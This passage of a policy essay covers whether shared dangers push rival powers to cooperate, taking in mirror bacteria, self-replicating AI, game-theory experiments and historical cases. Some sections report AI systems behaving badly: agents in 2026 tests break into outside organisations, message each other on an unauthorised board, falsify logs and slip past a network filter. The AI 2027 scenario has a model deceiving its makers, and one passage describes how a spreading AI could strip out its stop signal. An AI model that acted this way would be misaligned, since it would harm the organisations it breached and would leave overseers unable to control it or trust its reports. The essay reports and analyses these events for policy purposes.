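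Even if Cross and Carus are right, mirror life remains a danger, because a single laboratory might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Their argument gives strong reason to doubt that the great powers will stockpile mirror bacteria, but much weaker reason to doubt that a scientist who believes the organism is safe, or an agency with money and no clear purpose, would make it. They also warn that presenting biology as an existential threat can distort perceptions and waste resources. Kalra and colleagues share part of this concern, since they urge American officials to avoid statements that could encourage competition.

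### Software that copies itself

To spread by itself, an AI system would have to obtain money or computing power, copy the large files that contain its model, get those files running on another machine, and keep them running when people tried to shut them down.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tests these abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. It runs the tests in a closed environment and simulates outside services, such as payment processors, where it can. A model that can't do all the necessary tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that does them all in the tests might still fail to combine them in the real world, where companies check customers' identities and notice unpaid bills.

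In early tests, models could already do many of the separate tasks involved in self-replication, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these abilities were improving in the third quarter of 2025, though only in controlled, simplified settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described the increases as fast.

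These results may understate what current models can do, because they are about a year old and AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. As models pass more of the replication tests, developers will lose their simplest argument for safety, that the system is unable to spread. They will then have to rely on security measures and on the system not trying to spread.

A spreading program differs from a spreading organism in three ways that matter to rival governments. The first is that someone may be able to recall it. A programmer can make each copy check for a stop signal or delete itself after a certain date. In May 2017 a security researcher halted most of the spread of the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that each copy tried to contact before doing its damage. But a copy on a disconnected machine may never receive a stop signal, and a capable AI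 system might remove the code that responds to it. Copies that escaped a recall would survive to make more copies.

Infected computers are also much easier to repair than damaged ecosystems, which have no backup. A software company can distribute a fix to millions of machines within days, and owners can erase an infected computer and restore their files from a backup. This advantage depends on preparation, since many owners install fixes late or never, and some essential services can't shut down their computers for long.

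Cyberattacks and disease outbreaks are both hard to trace, but investigators of a cyberattack may have logs, payment records and older code to compare. The NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017, and in February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. By contrast, scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. An escaped AI model might be easy to trace to its developer, but this wouldn't show whether the developer had released it deliberately. A government whose power grid had just failed would have to decide whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

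AI systems also face a physical limit that a small worm does not, because a large model needs powerful chips. If only a million servers could each run one copy, the population would stop growing after about 20 doublings. Companies own most of those servers and could disconnect them if someone noticed in time. The hardware limit will weaken if developers learn to run equally capable models on ordinary computers.

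### Which replicators could a state use?

The table compares the three forms after release. The entries for machines and mirror bacteria are judgements about things that nobody has built.

| | Free-living machines | Mirror bacteria | Spreading software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Possible if the machines need outside instructions or special materials, otherwise poor | No known way to recall them | Often partial, but a capable AI system might resist it |
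| **Selectivity** | Possible in principle, but untested | Very poor, since people, animals and plants on every side might be vulnerable | Good if the code checks its target, poor if it attacks any machine it reaches |
| **Attribution** | Unknown, though few countries could make them at first | Difficult to prove, even if few laboratories had the necessary skills | Slow and open to dispute, but often possible |
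| **Defence** | Early detection and large numbers of prepared defensive machines | Prevention, since countermeasures would probably fail | Fixes, backups and disconnection |

Mirror bacteria come closest to being a danger that every government has a reason not to create. They offer little benefit, and whoever made them would have no obvious way to protect themselves. A government could still create them because it misjudged the danger, so agreement about the science matters more than a balance of military power.

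Replicating factories, at the other extreme, would be useful in war because their owner could keep them at home and switch them off. A short doubling time would make even a small delay dangerous. Gubrud's fear of an arms race therefore remains plausible if anyone builds such factories, even though the fear of gray goo has faded.

Software can be a weapon or a danger to its maker. States already use malicious programs that they can aim at chosen targets, and an AI system that found its own way through an enemy's networks would be more powerful still. The same system would endanger its maker if it stopped obeying orders. A rival would have trouble telling an obedient system from one about to escape, and the maker might not know either.

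## Have shared threats brought rivals together in the past?

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that war with outsiders makes peace inside a group. He was describing how one group unites against another, not how two hostile groups respond when something threatens both. People often apply his idea to the second case when they predict that a large enough danger would reconcile rival powers. Unity at home might even make peace abroad harder, for example if Americans united in fear of a Chinese AI project and their government then found it more difficult to agree with China on limits.

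### The boys at Robbers Cave

In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a famous experiment on reconciling rivals at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They brought in 22 boys aged about 11 in two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and then set the groups against each other in a tournament. Sherif's paper *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that the boys formed insulting stereotypes of the other group and avoided it even during pleasant activities.

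Shared meals and films did little to reduce hostility between the two groups of boys, the Eagles and the Rattlers. Staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone. The first, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, was a failure of the camp's water supply. Later the boys had to pool their money to rent a film and pull together on a rope to start a stalled truck. When hostility was at its worst, fewer than one in twelve of the friends the boys named belonged to the other group. By the end, the share was 23% for the Eagles and 36% for the Rattlers.

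Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists two earlier Sherif camps, in 1949 and 1953. In 1949 his team gave the boys a common enemy by having them play together against an outside team. This reduced the hostility, but Sherif turned to shared goals because uniting two groups against a third only creates a bigger conflict. The 1954 camp did not fully separate shared goals from a common enemy, though. Staff told the boys that vandals had cut off their water, so the Eagles and Rattlers may have been uniting partly against an imaginary enemy.

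The writer Gina Perry later studied newly released records and interviewed Sherif's associates and some of the boys, to whom she explained the experiment sixty years after it took place (Perry 2018, *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*). According to Australian Book Review, she found that Sherif abandoned and suppressed a 1953 study, nearly identical to Robbers Cave, when it didn't go to plan. In Perry's account, the boys in the 1953 study had made friends before the staff divided them, and they came to suspect the adults instead of each other. She also argues that the staff engineered much of what happened at Robbers Cave.

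*Them and Us* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) accepts that the experiment looks manipulated but points out that the theory might still be true. Even without manipulation, one pair of groups with no comparison group would be weak evidence. Adults also made sure that cooperation would solve each of the boys' problems and that neither side could gain by letting the other go thirsty, and nobody does this for governments.

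### When a threat feels personal

Other experiments test Sumner's idea with a game in which players choose whether to keep money or contribute it to their group. In one version, contributions only help the group. In another, contributions also take money from a rival group, so cooperating resembles joining an army. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) describes a 1994 experiment in which adding the rival group roughly doubled the rate of cooperation, from 27% to 55%.

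Their own experiment kept the payoffs the same and changed how the instructions described them. Some players read that their earnings depended on comparing the two groups' total contributions, which presented the rivals as a threat to the whole group. Conflict then raised contributions from 33% to 55% among players with a generous disposition, though the overall effect was small. When others read that each rival's contribution would reduce their own earnings, conflict lowered contributions from 61% to 31%.

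Weisel and Zultan conclude that people help their group when they think it is in danger, but help themselves when they think the danger is to them personally. They see a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Small disasters lead local companies to give more to charity, while major ones lead them to give less. After a cyclone, people who had met its victims became more generous in experimental games, but people whose own property was damaged became less so. These field results could have other causes, since someone who has just lost a house has less to give.

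A frightening AI accident could therefore push people in either direction. But contributing in the conflict games means hurting the other group, so the extra "cooperation" means people are more willing to fight. The games are not evidence that threats reconcile enemies.

### Does it help to know where disaster begins?

Experiments on climate change more closely resemble the problem of rivals who share a danger, because each player would rather leave the sacrifice to others. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), six students each received €40 and could give up to €4 of it to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If the fund fell short, they risked losing all their remaining money.

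Each student's fair share of the target was €20, which left the student with €20. If a group contributed nothing, each member could expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Greater danger produced more cooperation, but half the groups failed at 90% risk, even though cooperating would have left them five times as rich as contributing nothing. The students could see one another's contributions but could not talk.

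In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in groups of ten and let them announce their plans before acting. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1, and every chip paid each member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15.

With the threshold at 150 chips, each student's fair share was 15, which cost €6. The game is a stag hunt because a student who expected the others to buy exactly their fair share would not gain by buying less. The group would miss the threshold, and the student would lose €15.

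Barrett and Dannenberg then hid the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each chip the group bought beyond the first 100 reduced the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to every member. Adding the usual 5 cents, a €1 chip returned 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group. Although the disaster was the same, the game was now a prisoner's dilemma, because each member gained when others bought expensive chips but lost money by buying one.

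| | Groups that avoided disaster | Average target proposed | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold and damage known** | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| **Only the damage uncertain** | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| **Only the threshold uncertain** | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| **Both uncertain** | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Students who did not know the threshold proposed more than those who did, but did much less. At least three quarters of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold kept or exceeded their pledges. But cooperation was fragile even when everyone knew the threshold. In each of the two groups that failed, one student caused the disaster by breaking a pledge.

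Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made no significant difference. Governments that disagree about whether an AI disaster would kill millions or everyone might therefore still cooperate if they knew what would trigger it. But nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its makers lose control of it, so governments are in a position like that of the groups that all failed.

Governments may not need to know exactly where the danger point is in order to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation depends on whether uncertainty about the tipping point is above or below a certain level. Research that narrowed the range of plausible danger points could therefore help even without finding the exact one. Governments might also agree on a limit well below the danger point, but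 this would not have the same effect, because each government would know that crossing the limit slightly was probably safe.

The players in these experiments were not rivals. Nobody profited from another player's loss or gained power by bringing the disaster closer. Rivals should find cooperation harder, although governments have tools the students lacked, such as inspections and sanctions.

### Foreign threats and national unity

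The United States is a hard test for the idea that foreign threats unite a country, because its parties are so hostile to each other. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) examined 71 security crises between 1873 and 2015. Myrick used a computer program to predict each legislator's party from speeches about the country that had caused the crisis. If the parties had united, their speeches should have become harder to tell apart. This effect was small and inconsistent, and came mostly from crises before 1940.

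Myrick also used 1,457 opinion polls from 1953 to 2012 to compare how Democrats and Republicans rated the president. The gap between their ratings narrowed during crises, but half of that effect had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later. Elections and divisions in Congress explained much more of the variation. The unity that followed the September 2001 attacks lasted longer but was gone within two years.

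In her third study, in June 2019, some American adults read a report on the threat from China and others read nothing. When the report came from nonpartisan experts, the gap between the parties' views of that threat was about a third as large as in the group that read nothing. When the same report came from President Trump, the gap was twice as large as in the group that read nothing. Democrats and Republicans did not come to like each other significantly more in either case.

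The messenger's polarising effect may have been temporary. When other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023, both parties already saw China as a threat, and warnings made their supporters more hawkish whoever delivered them. Supporters of the two parties still disliked each other as much as before.

Foreign threats may not unite a public unless its leaders agree about them. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) found that vivid foreign threats reduced polarisation only when policymakers agreed about the threat, and that this unity made the public more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China. According to PoliSciData's summary, *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*, Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee (2025) found that external threats made Americans identify more strongly with their nation, mainly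 by making them more hostile to foreigners.

These findings weaken the case that fear of a rival's AI will lead to an agreement with that rival. A warning about an AI system that nobody controls might work differently because it doesn't name a foreign enemy, but none of these studies tested such a warning. Covid-19 wasn't a foreign enemy either, and Myrick notes that American views of it still divided along party lines.

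### States with several rivals

Governments have made concessions to rivals when they faced a more pressing enemy. Akcinaroglu, Radziszewski and Diehl (2014), in *The Effects of Rivalry on Rivalry*, studied long-running rivalries from 1966 to 1999. States facing a small number of severe threats tended to accommodate the rivals not responsible for them, which freed resources for dealing with the threats. The American opening to China in 1972 fits this pattern. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border three years earlier, and both Washington and Beijing wanted help against Moscow.

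*Web of Links* (Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski, 2017) argues that a threatened state is more likely to approach a rival that has economic ties to other countries, because those ties give the rival influence that could calm the crisis. A rival is less likely to respond if it has military alliances with the state's other enemies.

Most improvements in relations between rivals do not last. Radziszewski and Berkowitz, in *Managing Conflict Between International Rivals*, count a state as accommodating an enemy in a given year if its friendly gestures outnumber its hostile ones. After a militarised dispute, accommodation lasted for a year in half of the cases and for five years in only a fifth. It lasted longer when one side was much stronger or when the states had several other rivals, and was less likely to last when either state had a political or economic crisis at home.

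This is better evidence than the national-unity studies because it concerns rivals making peace with each other. But the shared threat in these cases is another state. Making peace with one rival to confront another shifts hostility and may not reduce the total. If the danger comes from the rivals' own laboratories, they have no third party to confront.

### Six cases

Six historical cases help to separate the size of a danger from the other things that affect cooperation.

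| | Who was in danger? | How visible was it? | Could one side escape or profit? | Could others check compliance? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alliance of 1941–45** | Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | Their enemies had already attacked | Yes, by making a separate peace | Partly, since battles were visible but secret talks were not | Unity until victory, then the Cold War |
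| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Everyone, in a future war | Two cities lay in ruins, but neither rival's own | Yes, by keeping or acquiring the bomb | Only with intrusive inspections | No agreement |
| **Partial test ban, 1963** | Everyone exposed to fallout | Scientists could measure it in milk and teeth | Little, since tests could move underground | Yes, largely from abroad | A treaty, but the arms race continued |
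| **Smallpox eradication, 1959–80** | Mainly poor countries, and others through travel | Patients had an unmistakable rash | Not in public health, though the virus could be a weapon | Yes, by searching for cases | Eradication |
| **Ozone treaty, 1987** | Everyone | Satellites mapped the damage | Yes, by continuing to sell the chemicals | Yes, from production records and air samples | Near-total phase-out |
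| **Covid-19, from 2020** | Everyone | Obvious within weeks | Partly, by securing supplies and shifting blame | Poorly, since the WHO could not force its way in | Little cooperation between the United States and China |

The alliance of the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States against Nazi Germany is the usual example of enemies uniting, and it formed only after Germany had first divided its opponents. In August 1939, while Britain and France were trying to negotiate an alliance with Moscow, Hitler offered Stalin a better deal that included part of Poland. The Soviet Union joined Britain only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. The United States sent the Soviets about $11 billion in supplies over the course of the war. In January 1942 the allies promised not to make a separate peace, but in March 1945 Stalin accused the Americans and British of trying to arrange one in Italy.

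The Allies in the Second World War prepared for rivalry with each other while they were still fighting Germany together. The Americans and British hid the atomic bomb project from Stalin, whose spies were stealing its secrets. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and by June 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. A hostile superintelligence that could bargain might begin by offering a deal to one of the rival powers, as Hitler did with Stalin in 1939.

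Less than a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country, with no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections settled later. Either order required one side to trust the other when it was most exposed, which is Fearon's commitment problem. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

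The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but in 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had covered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both leaders another reason to seek an agreement. Talks on banning all tests broke down over how many inspections each country would allow, so the negotiators left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. The treaty protected people from fallout but allowed the arms race to continue, and each superpower conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

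Eradicating smallpox required less compromise because neither superpower wanted the other's citizens to catch it. A Soviet health official proposed eradication in 1958, an American later ran the World Health Organization's programme, and the Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. An outbreak anywhere could spread to countries that had eliminated the disease, so each side benefited from the other's work abroad, much like the defenders in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model when an attack targets the weakest point. Yet the Soviet Union was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon while it helped to eradicate the disease.

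The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, is probably the most encouraging case. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying this layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. American officials estimated that the treaty's benefits to the United States were more than a hundred times its costs, and that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes.

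The treaty gave more reluctant countries a reason to join by restricting trade with any that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country loses more from these restrictions than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to. Richer countries also paid poorer ones to switch away from the banned chemicals. When emissions of one of these chemicals began rising again in the 2010s, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

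Covid-19 was visible everywhere and killed millions of people, including many in the United States and China. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which let researchers around the world start work on vaccines. But by March a Chinese official was suggesting that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump was calling it "the Chinese virus". The UN Security Council took until July to call for a global ceasefire, partly because the two governments disagreed over mentioning the World Health Organization. Each government could protect its own population first and had something to gain from blaming the other.

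### Reagan's alien invasion

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev later recalled that he said yes and Reagan replied that the Americans would do the same. In a 1987 speech to the United Nations, Reagan wondered "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced an alien threat, then suggested that war was such a threat. Gorbachev said that year that he would not dispute the point, but thought it was too early to worry about aliens when humanity had more urgent problems.

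Reagan and Gorbachev declared at Geneva that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In Reykjavik the next year they came close to agreeing on enormous cuts to their arsenals, but the talks failed over Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan offered to share the technology. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. He therefore saw a shield against everyone's missiles as an American advantage. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

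The arms agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev had stronger causes than their conversation about aliens. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and he dropped his demand that any agreement include limits on missile defence. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had shown Soviet leaders how hard it was to deal with one damaged reactor, let alone a nuclear war. Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The conversation may have helped them see each other as human beings with a common interest, but it did not make either trust a promise he could not check.

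### Why great powers put national security first

Political scientist Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examines why great powers so often fail to treat dangers to humanity as overriding priorities. It builds on the idea that something becomes a security issue when leaders persuade people that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures. "Macrosecuritization" means doing this for a threat to humanity as a whole. Sears argues that it requires agreement among the great powers, because they have most of the means to respond and are often the source of the danger.

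Rivalry makes that agreement difficult because the same technology supports two warnings: that it could destroy everyone, which is a reason for common control, and that an enemy might master it first, which is a reason to hurry. A government that already fears its rival will usually find the second warning more convincing, and defence officials have more influence than scientists who speak for humanity.

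In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was finished. He hoped this would prevent an arms race. The two leaders rejected the idea in September. They treated Bohr's warning about a shared danger as a possible danger to their own countries, and ordered inquiries to make sure he was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

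Sears's account fits the Baruch Plan better than it fits the successes. The superpowers were rivals in 1946, when they failed to agree on controlling the bomb, but they were still rivals when they banned atmospheric tests, eradicated smallpox and protected the ozone layer. Rivalry alone can't explain the difference. Later cooperation required each side to give up less. Atmospheric testing and CFCs had acceptable substitutes, but in 1946 the bomb had none. Sears's account is therefore most persuasive for technologies that could decide who wins the rivalry, which is how many officials see advanced AI.

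### When have threats united rivals?

The three peacetime agreements succeeded because the rivals gave up little military strength and outsiders could verify their restraint without much access to secret sites. The wartime alliance required enormous sacrifices, but its members were already under attack and had lost hope of a tolerable separate peace. The size and visibility of a danger were not enough to make rivals cooperate. Nuclear war was the worst of the six dangers, yet it produced the clearest failure. Covid-19 also failed to bring rivals together, though it was at least as visible as the ozone hole.

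An agreement on AI would be more likely to work if, like the nuclear test ban, it prohibited the most dangerous activities and left rivals free to compete in other ways. Governments would first have to work out which activities those are and how to detect them from abroad. Detection would be harder than it was for nuclear tests, because a training run produces no fallout.

Six cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, since the successes tended to have several of them together. The cases are also famous, and less famous ones might suggest a different answer. More fundamentally, people can study only the history of a civilisation that survived. Suppose a thousand civilisations each face five crises, and rivals have a 20% chance of destroying themselves in each one. About 330 civilisations will survive, and historians in every one of them will find that rivals held back in all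 five crises. If the chance were 1%, about 950 would survive, with exactly the same record.

Humanity's survival so far may be some evidence that rivals can be trusted to hold back, because survival is more likely if the risk is low. Philosophers disagree about how strong this evidence is, since nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone. Smaller failures, such as those over Covid-19, avoid this problem because people survived to record them. Near misses are also informative. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire and another officer on board talked him out of it.

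## How governments respond to AI accidents, in exercises and in 2026

When an AI system shuts down a power grid, the government has to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. That decision will affect whether it asks its rivals for help or retaliates against them. Planners have rehearsed this decision in games and written scenarios. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into real organisations, and the United States and China agreed to set up a way to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

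### An attack with no clear author

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" games for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The format goes back to exercises RAND ran in the 1990s on nuclear weapons and cyberwar. Players work through a crisis set in the near future, then discuss what the government should do today to prepare for it.

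RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as senior American officials responding to cyberattacks that had killed people and disrupted essential services. Nobody knew whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system acting without orders was responsible, and the players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. A government can threaten or punish a state, but threats may not deter runaway software, and stopping it may require help from the same state the officials suspect. The lessons included the need to trace such attacks faster, make infrastructure more resilient, and set up lines of communication with rivals before a crisis.

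A line of communication helps only if the messages are believable. Suppose the officials think there is a 40% chance that their rival attacked on purpose and a 60% chance that it lost control of an AI system. If the rival says it was an accident, they learn little, because an attacker would say the same. An early warning with records that engineers can check is more informative. If a government that had lost control would send one 80% of the time, and an attacker only 10% of the time, receiving one should lower the officials' estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 40% to about 8%. But not receiving one should raise it to 75%. A warning system can therefore make an innocent government look guilty if it doesn't send a warning, perhaps because it doesn't yet know about the accident.

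Games like RAND's can show what officials would need to know and which options they might overlook, such as the mutual restraint that the British army left out of its 1903 railway memorandum. They can't show how likely any outcome is, because the designers choose the crisis and the players know that nobody will die. If nine groups out of ten chose to call Beijing, that would not mean a real president had a 90% chance of doing so. Repeating the game would give a better estimate of how people respond to that script, but not of how often such a crisis will happen.

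### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its AI systems do more and more of its research, and a Chinese competitor is only months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and the public learns of this in October 2027. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

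In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after quick fixes, because a pause might give China the lead. The fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. This successor makes a deal with China's AI, which is also disloyal to its makers. The two governments think they are getting a peace treaty, enforced by an AI that both countries helped build. In 2030 that AI uses biological weapons to wipe out humanity.

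In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, researchers catch it lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company then builds systems whose reasoning people can read. The US government pools the leading American companies' computing power to stay ahead of China. The race continues with safer American systems and also ends in a treaty. Humanity survives, but a very small group controls the most powerful AI.

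Both endings include a treaty between the United States and China, so the treaty does not by itself explain why humanity survives in only one of them. It protects people only if the AI systems that negotiate and enforce it are trustworthy. The United States begins the slowdown without China's consent. It can do so because it is ahead and has more computing power, so the scenario is a poor guide to what a country without a lead would do. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not present the slowdown ending as a recommendation.

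The scenario is most useful for showing what its committee lacks, which is a test that can distinguish a system that has become honest from one that has learned to hide its dishonesty. Without such a test, the quick fixes appear to work. A real government could fund research on these tests without believing that the rest of the scenario will happen. The whole scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, all 20 will happen only about 1% of the time.

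### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

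VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. VOA also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

In these incidents, as in the RAND scenario, it was not immediately clear who was responsible. For a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, even the company that had built the agents had not established that they carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the American government would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week, and by the reasoning above, Beijing might have taken its silence as a sign of guilt.

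The responses came mostly from companies and US politicians. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it announced a much broader pause after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

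None of this tested how rival governments behave when one country's AI harms the other. Hugging Face and the Australian government could complain to an American company without suspecting an American attack, but a Chinese victim might have been much more suspicious.

### The companies' calls to slow down together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, but ETV Bharat reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

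These statements are consistent with a stag hunt, but a company that wanted to look responsible and had no intention of slowing down could also make them. Anthropic committed only to accepting the outside evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators might lead a company to slow down, but accepting them doesn't commit it to doing so. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay.

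OpenAI's pauses are better evidence, because the company lost time while its competitors kept working. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions show that a company may stop when it finds alarming failures in its own systems, but they are weaker evidence of whether companies would slow down together before anything had gone wrong.

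Some people in the industry have since gone further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM. Wang doubts that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and he wants researchers to leave the "default path". In response, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

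A slowdown by American companies alone would leave out their Chinese competitors. The companies can't negotiate with Beijing on behalf of the United States, so a slowdown that includes both countries depends on the two governments.

### What the two governments agreed in September

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI before any of these break-ins, and met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about its risks. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing protections for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he thought the talks would probably not be happening if China were ahead. He wanted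 to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them worldwide.

Bessent pressed for an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's late-September visit to Washington. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during their latest trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News says Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it.

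The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). That night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The dialogue would next meet by November. It was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

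Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both statements. Xi's sounds more cautious, but it did not commit China to slowing its own AI development.

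Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a break-in that did little damage might go unreported, even if it was the first sign that a system was escaping control.

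Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning might have to explain how an agent got past a company's defences, which could help the rival attack that company. If governments left out those details, their warnings would be harder to check.

### What changed in November

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York that the Treasury released on 11 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he did not say when the channel would start or how it would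 handle alerts.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations could rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, although China's Commerce Ministry had threatened that week to retaliate against the new restrictions.

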